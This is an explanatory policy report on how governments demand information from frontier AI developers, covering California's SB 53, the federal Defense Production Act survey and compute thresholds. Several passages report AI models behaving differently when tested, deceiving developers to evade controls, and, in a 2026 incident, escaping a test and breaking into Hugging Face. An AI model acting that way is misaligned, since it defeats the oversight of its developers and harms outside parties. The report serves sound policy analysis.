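# Government powers to demand information from frontier AI developers before technical standards exist

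## Why governments ask for information before technical standards exist

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report what they are training, how they secure it, which tests they run and what goes wrong. The two main cases are American. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department sent selected AI companies a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has required large developers to publish safety documents and report certain dangerous incidents to the state.

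Both governments acted without a test for whether an AI model is too dangerous, because no such test exists. Regulators of older industries take such tests for granted. US law, for example, limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test whether a toy complies.

### Models, training runs and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write text, produce computer code and carry out many other tasks. It is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. In a training run, developers feed the network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance. Anyone who copies the resulting weights has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,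 Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers train a model's weights rather than design them, so they learn what the model can do mostly by testing it. These tests are called evaluations. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems try to make the model do something harmful. Companies and governments already base important decisions about releasing models partly on evaluation results.

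*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do, while risk depends on how likely and how severe harm would be. If a model can answer expert questions about viruses, for example, how much that raises the likelihood of an attack depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and whether a would-be attacker can get the materials. Developers have little guidance on how to estimate risk from test results.

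The score itself can also be unreliable. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will, and so underestimate what it can do. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score, which makes it hard to compare different companies' models. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A red team's failure to find problems is weak evidence that none exist, because the result depends on who is on the team, their instructions and the tools they give the model.

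Frontier AI lacks an evaluation science, meaning methods that would let outsiders trust, compare and repeat tests and infer real-world risk from them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called the techniques of the time "nascent and ad hoc". More than a year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described the field as still immature and listed the gap between laboratory results and real-world behaviour among its unsolved problems.

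### Duties to inform and duties to act

A law forbidding the release of any model above a certain risk level would impose a conduct duty, a rule about how a company may build or run its product. To enforce it, officials would need a definition of that risk level, a test for it and a way to resolve disagreements between the company's test results and the regulator's. A rule requiring companies to report what they are training and how they tested it needs none of these. This is an information duty, and companies can comply with it immediately. However, a company with a poor test also complies if it describes that test accurately.

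*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws a similar line between "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, and "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. The paper argues that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Its process category is somewhat wider than information duties, since it includes whistleblower protections and mandatory outside assessments, but most of the fifteen measures it proposes mainly require developers to document information and hand it over.

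A duty to run a particular test sounds procedural, but a regulator who imposes it has to show that the test is worth its cost. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on this problem, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reports that they produced no clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when such a demand is proportionate. A government can avoid the problem by asking only about the tests a company has chosen to run.

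A demand for information still needs one measurement to determine which developers must answer. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, though the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results require a model to test, and effects on society appear only after its release. They also consider compute a weak predictor of risk, partly because algorithms keep getting more efficient, and would use it at most as a simple first filter.

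The harm done by an inaccurate threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. Wrongly including a harmless model can keep it off the market if the threshold triggers a ban, but if it triggers a reporting requirement, Casper and colleagues observe, a few companies do more paperwork than intended. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the model goes unreported and officials may take the lack of a report as a sign of safety.

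### The case for asking first

The argument for starting with information is that developers have far better access than anyone else to the facts about their systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, starts from this observation. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep those facts to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten some users in 2023, the company patched the product but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

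Governments need the same facts to write any later rule. Kolt and colleagues argue that policymakers cannot decide what regulation should aim at without knowing how companies design and use the technology. They cite the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and finance, where supervisors see new products early. They propose that developers report how they build and deploy models, what risks and harms they find, and what they do about them. Only government would receive the commercially sensitive facts about development, but other participating developers and independent experts would also see the safety information.

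An agency also learns which information to request by making requests. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, makes this point about the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the 2024 survey. He argues that an agency needs institutional experience to work out what to collect and how to interpret it, and he expected regular reporting to build that experience. The argument is persuasive, but it holds only if the agency keeps the job long enough to become good at it.

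Legal requirements may also affect what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing about dangers, because an engineer's worried email may turn up later in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues infer that without a legal requirement, developers will tend to keep sparse records of dangers, and that a duty to document, backed by outside scrutiny, would reverse the incentive. Kolt and colleagues, however, see a risk that developers who must disclose safety test results will test less rigorously. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the rest of the law, for instance on whether it requires testing as well as disclosure. Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding companies from liability arising from their reports.

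*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* put these arguments into a form that a legislature could use. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He then asked three senior academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on what California should do. The group's report argued that if the evidence is thin, the state should make rules that generate it. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, did not endorse any particular bill.

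Bommasani and colleagues named their approach "trust but verify". The state relies on developers' expertise and lets them describe their own practices, but it also gives independent evaluators room to test the models and protects employees who speak up. They drew the case for both trust and verification from history. ExxonMobil's own researchers forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, and some people who commented on their draft thought the comparison unfair to companies that already publish safety reports. But AI developers' disclosure was patchy. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they make public, the average was 31 percent for measures to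 reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

The report also explains why disclosure is useful to governments in particular. Officials buy AI systems and need to know what they are buying. If they know what safety practices developers already follow, they can judge whether further rules are necessary. They also have few enforcement staff, and can direct those staff better if they know which developers take the least care.

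Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Requiring developers to report information looks like a way out, because a mistaken reporting rule does limited damage and officials may learn something even from a clumsy one.

### Whether disclosure postpones protection

Critics of this approach fear that it will lead to no real change. A reporting law lets a legislature say it has dealt with AI, and lets companies say the state regulates them, without requiring anyone to build or run a model differently. Some scholars call the pursuit of openness without substantive change "transparency washing".

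The California Report (Bommasani et al.) describes how federal law began in 1966 to require a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking may be hazardous to health. The tobacco companies had lobbied for that line over a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The weak federal rules then blocked tougher state ones. The report concludes that disclosure has to be robust, but one could as easily conclude that a mild disclosure rule took the place of protection for years.

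Defenders reply that much depends on who receives the information. If companies publish it, journalists, researchers and civil society groups can press for action even when officials do not. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to settle in advance how they will analyse the reports and base decisions on them. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a developer takes a risk by being careless. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) accept the premise of the objection in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

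Some opponents of regulation have the reverse worry, that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that any such rules would come from people persuaded by the evidence. That is a fair answer, but the first group of critics still has a point, because a duty to report information doesn't itself lead to stricter rules. Someone in government has to read the reports, understand them and have the authority and the will to act, and Kolt and colleagues count weak institutional capacity among the main threats to their own scheme. Whether disclosure delays protection therefore has to be judged by what particular governments did with the information they received.

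### From pledges to law

Companies had already promised some of this voluntarily. In 2023 several leading developers pledged to the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Some also promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

Bullock argues that the pledges were not enough because nobody could enforce them and their loose wording let companies share whatever they wanted, whenever they wanted. Casper and colleagues add that voluntary disclosure can mislead, since a company will naturally select the facts that flatter it. Even a well-intentioned company can lose customers or face lawsuits if it is candid about incidents, and Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back unless they know that their competitors face the same exposure.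 Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) also makes the case for a level playing field, and presents SB 53 as a way to write into law a later set of voluntary commitments, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The move from pledges to law took about two years. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers to report their training activities, the ownership of model weights and the results of red-team tests to the federal government. BIS sent out its survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed requiring such reports every quarter. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that same month. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposal, and the states took the lead. The California working group published its final report on 17 June 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53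 in response on 9 July, Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. During 2026 AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, documenting dangers that had been hypothetical when SB 53 passed. By December 2026 the federal government was again debating what to ask of developers.

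## Which facts can be reported without mature tests

A developer can report how many chips it used to train a model without knowing whether the model is dangerous. To report that the model poses little risk, it needs tests that measure danger and a sound way of reasoning from the results. Most of what governments request falls between these two. The reportable facts can be ranked roughly from least to most dependent on evaluation science as countable quantities, documents and arrangements, events, raw test results, and conclusions about risk.

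The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have mixed all of these in a single questionnaire. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts such duties by subject: notices before large training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety tests. This grouping is natural for drafting a form but less helpful to the official who reads the answers, because some answers are easy to check and others depend on research methods that do not yet exist.

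### Counting chips, days and operations

The countable facts include the size and location of a computing cluster, the dates of a training run and the training compute. A cluster is a group of chips linked fast enough to work on one job. BIS proposed to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster with network links above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The peak is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a family of language models, gives the rated speed of Nvidia's B200 chip as 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would need about 44,000 of them to reach the BIS threshold. That many chips are difficult to hide. Belfield compares frontier AI with nuclear energy on this point, because both need large, expensive and visible plants.

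Training compute takes more work. Developers usually estimate it from the number of parameters, which are the model's weights, and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the standard approximations. Passing one token through a model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A training step costs about six, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. This gives the formula:

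training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the usual legal threshold of 10^26. With 5 percent more data, or 42 trillion tokens, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Even the unit of computation, the operation, needs a definition. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together, and BIS told companies to count the pair as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report 4.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 9.6 × 10^25 for the same model. SB 53 refers only to "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't specify how to count the pair, although the industry's convention matches the BIS rule.

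The other method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to training compute, and the *Thomson* report follows the hardware method set out there:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second and a utilisation of 40 percent performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30 percent utilisation, the same run takes almost 39 days. In either case, a company could start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly reports, so a government that wants to know beforehand has to ask about plans. BIS proposed notices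 covering plans for the following six months.

An official who can see both sets of records can compare the total from the formula, which uses facts about the model and its data, with the total from the hardware method, which uses facts about chips and time. The two should roughly agree. Outsiders have less access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates training compute from parameters and data where developers disclose them, or from the quantity of hardware and the length of the run. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure then depends on tests.

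A count can also mislead because the company is careless or dishonest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not track the exact compute they use in training. The *Thomson* team measured utilisation in some of its runs and used those values to help estimate the total for its large model, so even a developer that publishes its arithmetic may be estimating part of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer with its own data centre could deliberately misreport its computing, claiming that 80 percent goes to inference (running finished models for users) when the whole data centre is working on one training run.

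Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips perform. They concede that simple logs would not hold up against determined cheating, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their scheme is meant to verify how a company divides its computing between research and other uses, rather than to measure a single run. But a 6 percent error would still make it unclear whether the example model falls above or below the line.

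### Where the count depends on definitions

The formula suits a single long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now do a lot of training after that run, much of it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Only this last step changes the model, but producing the attempts also uses computing power.

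Researchers disagree about what to include when counting training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the model's attempts, a comparison with a reference copy of the model, and the weight updates. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the weight updates, leaving out the steps for which its training software reports no figures. The *Thomson* team went further than both by including the 32 chips that ran a separate model to judge the answers.

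This choice can decide whether a model is reportable. In the setup that *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured, with a model of about 8 billion parameters, generating attempts took 89 percent of the operations and training updates took 11 percent. One reason was that the algorithm discarded every group of attempts with identical scores, which were of no use for training. Suppose the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model then spends 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning updates. If it counts only the updates, its total is 9.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If it also counts the attempts, in the proportion that *Divergent Paths* found, reinforcement learning adds about 9.1 × 10^24 and the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it. The proportion varies, and *Planner-R1* predicts that the two parts will be of similar size in its own setting, but even a small addition can put a model over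 the threshold if it is already close.

SB 53 partly answers this. According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it months later. The statute does not specify whether the computing for reinforcement learning includes the attempts. The natural reading is that it does, since the training cannot happen without them, but a developer that wanted the lower figure would have some grounds for excluding them.

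A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train and run it. For such a model, the formula needs the number of active parameters per token rather than the total. If the example model had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion per token, its training compute would be 9.6 × 10^24, a tenth of the earlier figure and just under the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute tenfold.

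Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. SB 53 adds together the operations used to train a model and its modified versions, but a distilled model is usually a new model, and the definition doesn't clearly include the operations used to train the stronger one. New York's law at first covered distilled models explicitly. Legislators removed that clause in March 2026 in favour of California's wording, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a critique of the compute threshold by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

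A regulator must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. The amount of compute used is a poor guide to that decision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training, yet fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

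The difficulty grows when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. A small firm that downloads the weights of a very large model and fine-tunes them with little compute therefore appears to have no duties under SB 53.

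### Documents, arrangements and events

A government can also ask who holds a model's weights, who may copy them, what security protects them and who has the authority to stop a release. The company can answer from its own records without testing the model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish several of these arrangements in their frontier AI frameworks, including their security practices for unreleased weights and their internal governance.

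Outsiders can learn a lot from reading developers' published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Outsiders can find such gaps without access to the model, but they need interviews or an inspection to learn whether staff follow the policy. For example, a company may sincerely adopt a rule that two managers must approve every copy of the model's weights, yet staff may not follow it when one manager is away.

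METR found that AI companies' safety policies commit them to evaluate whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, such as helping to develop biological weapons. Without mature tests, an official can still confirm that a company has made this commitment, but whether the company has kept it depends partly on how well its tests detect the capability.

Events include thefts of weights, break-ins and cases in which a developer loses control of a model. A company learns of them from its logs, its staff or the victims. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). When someone outside the company witnesses an event like this, investigators can compare that person's account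 with the company's. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, investigators have only the employees' accounts and the logs.

The number of reported events is a poor measure of safety, because a company that monitors its models more closely will find more to report. Some legal definitions of an incident also require more judgement than others. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which a coroner or a hospital can confirm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company can record the deception as an event, but it has to judge the risk to decide whether the law requires a report.

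### Test results and conclusions about risk

A raw test result records what happened when particular testers gave a particular model a set of tasks. BIS proposed to collect red-team results on several dangers, including whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to acquire biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. If a developer reports that its model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks, establishing that this happened doesn't require a mature science of evaluation. An outsider with access to the same model, tasks and tools can repeat the test, and one without access can at least ask for the logs.

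A test result misleads readers who take it as a measure of what the model could do for other users. For example, the test may have used weak tools, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The company also chooses which tests to run and which results to pass on. SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but not to include raw results, so the public sees what the company selects.

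Conclusions about risk depend most on the missing science. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company that considers this risk low has combined its test results with assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the model's behaviour outside the laboratory. No measurement would settle whether the company is right, but an outsider can examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether other experts would draw it too.

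The law can punish a developer more easily for lying about risk than for making a mistake. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. While the field's methods for assessing risk remain weak, a wrong conclusion may well be reasonable.

### Compute as a trigger for reporting

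Training compute differs from the other facts because legislators also use it to decide who must report them. The California, New York and Illinois laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, as does the July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office. This threshold was not based on a measurement of danger. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it and points out that no model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023.

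The threshold applies to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and it applies early. SB 53 covers a developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Belfield accepts that selecting models by their dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but by the time developers discover those capabilities, someone may have stolen the weights. He expected regulators to deal with the five to ten biggest companies. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

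A fixed computing threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the European threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Many of these will be well behind the best models of their time, and the Center for Data Innovation calls the duties on their developers a compliance tax.

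The compute threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Compute became a popular proxy for capability because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* explains, a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. But this relationship holds only for a given training method, and the law firm Cravath (2026) notes that better data and newer designs let developers reach the same sophistication with fewer operations.

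Computing used after training further weakens the relationship between training compute and capability. A model that works through a problem at length before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can outperform what its training compute would suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that developers now combine several models with other software, so some of the capability and risk comes from the combination. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds are still a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable, but that they do not govern what happens after training. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

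A reporting threshold could count both training compute and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it acknowledges would be imperfect. Both quantities can be counted, but someone would have to choose the weights, presumably by comparing models' test results. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Those are the right thing to target, but the duty to report would then depend on evaluations that governments do not yet trust. As a compromise, the EU lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

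Compute is a poor proxy for danger, but it can be good enough for choosing which companies to question. Doctors invite people for cancer screening by age, although age is a weak predictor of whether a particular person has cancer, because the invitation costs little and the examination that follows is more informative. The extra paperwork for a company that the threshold wrongly includes is also modest. BIS estimated that its proposed survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

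Screening patients by age works only if the examination covers more than their age. Similarly, a company that trains one model above the compute threshold will often make smaller, distilled and specialised models as well, so a threshold that misses those models may still identify their developer. The government benefits only if it then asks about the company's other work. BIS could do this, since its questions could include any information about risks of concern to national security. SB 53 ties most of its duties to frontier models, so a large developer need not publish a transparency report on a distilled model below the threshold, however capable it is. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

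A compute threshold also misses dangerous developers that never make a large model. BIS planned to cover one such case, models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, in another survey. These models had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. SB 53 has no equivalent, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require another law.

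Belfield and others who favoured compute thresholds intended them to be adjusted over time. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until they amend the law. The California Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026 and must deliver its first report by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets these criteria well, so the review may keep it even though it is a poor measure of capability. Bommasani and colleagues had urged governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues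 still list which companies to cover among California's open decisions.

### What an outsider can check

The threshold determines only which developers have to answer. How much officials can rely on an answer depends on the kind of fact it contains, and the available checks are weaker for facts that bear more directly on how dangerous a model is.

| Kind of fact | Example | Check open to an outsider | What remains uncertain after the check |
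|---|---|---|---|
| Countable quantities | Training compute, cluster size, dates | Recalculate the figure from model and data, then compare it with chips and running time | Which computing belongs in the total |
| Documents and arrangements | Security rules, authority to stop a release | Read the document, compare it with those of competitors, interview staff, inspect the site | Whether people follow the rules under pressure |
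| Events | Theft of weights, a break-in by a model | Compare the report with logs and the accounts of victims and employees | How many events nobody noticed |
| Raw test results | Score on a set of hacking tasks | Repeat the test on the same model or examine the logs | What the model could do with other tools or more attempts |
| Conclusions about risk | A finding that internal use poses little catastrophic risk | Examine the reasoning and seek other experts' opinions | Whether the conclusion is correct |

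## The federal reporting order under the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start demanding information from AI developers, including the location of their computing clusters and the results of their red-team tests.

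### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so, and to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. "Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses. The order's definition, which BIS repeated in the Federal Register, covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many contexts. The models also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from those abilities.

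With no agreed test for such abilities, the order relied on numerical thresholds. Until Commerce set technical conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a Future of Life Institute comment to BIS, quotes the order's definition of a large cluster: machines in a single data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

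Developers had to tell Commerce about:

- any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of relevant red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

BIS also listed a fourth, open-ended item covering other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

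The order accounted for the lack of testing standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

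### The information power in section 705

A president needs authority from Congress to make private companies answer questions. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 so the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act's best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of others and pay companies to expand production.

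Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require companies to keep records, to inspect their premises and to take sworn testimony. He may use these powers whenever "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. Congress specified that the power to obtain information extends to studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

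BIS normally uses section 705 to survey one industry at a time. It asks companies about their employees, suppliers, finances, production and research, usually because the Defense Department, NASA or another agency wants to know whether the industry can meet the agency's needs. Bullock describes these surveys as one-off exercises that end in a long written assessment. BIS had already assessed the AI industry this way once, in 1994.

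Section 705 makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to answer, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the threat of prosecuting an executive is probably the stronger deterrent.

Section 705 also protects companies' answers, which BIS treats as confidential business information. The law forbids anyone to publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. A company can therefore report a security weakness without alerting competitors or attackers. But researchers and journalists cannot see the answers either, so only officials can judge whether a company's tests were any good.

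### Whether Biden stretched the law

Soon after Biden signed the order, prominent Republicans objected that he was using a wartime production law to regulate software. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, later made the same case in a comment to BIS. According to Bullock's summary, the comment argued that the DPA is an emergency statute, and that the government should not use it outside emergencies for purposes without a direct link to defense production. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992. After signing a renewal of the Act, he remarked that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

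Mehra (2025) sets out the legal argument at length in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The president may collect information only to administer the Act, which Mehra reads as a law meant to keep critical goods available. Earlier presidents used it for goods and projects such as ventilators, vaccines and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports looked more like groundwork for future regulation than support for defense production.

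Mehra also expected the order to face difficulty in court. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. A federal appeals court reviewing an order by President Clinton had also required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

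Bullock considers the critics' policy argument reasonable but their legal argument weak. He points out that nothing in the DPA requires a survey to be a one-off or limits the Act to boosting defense production. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge who in 2021 studied the Act as a tool for governing AI. Baker predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government used section 705 on AI companies, but also wrote that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong".

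Both sides cite the Act's history. Congress has widened its definition of national defense, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bullock takes this as evidence that the Act reaches well beyond weapons, and notes that presidents of both parties have used it that way, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Mehra replies that each addition covers something concrete, and that presidents of both parties have overreached. Mehra's examples include Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's use of the Act to speed up baby formula production.

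When BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it noted that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for work where an accident could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also wanted red-team results so that it could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

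This answers much of Mehra's objection. The aims that Mehra criticises as too remote from defense, such as preventing fraud and discrimination, come from the order's general statements of purpose, whereas section 4.2 requires information about training, security and dangerous capabilities. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and the order's questions about protecting weights are similar. The paperwork was not economically significant either. BIS expected its permanent rule to take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million even at $200 an hour. Companies would also not have needed permission to release a model.

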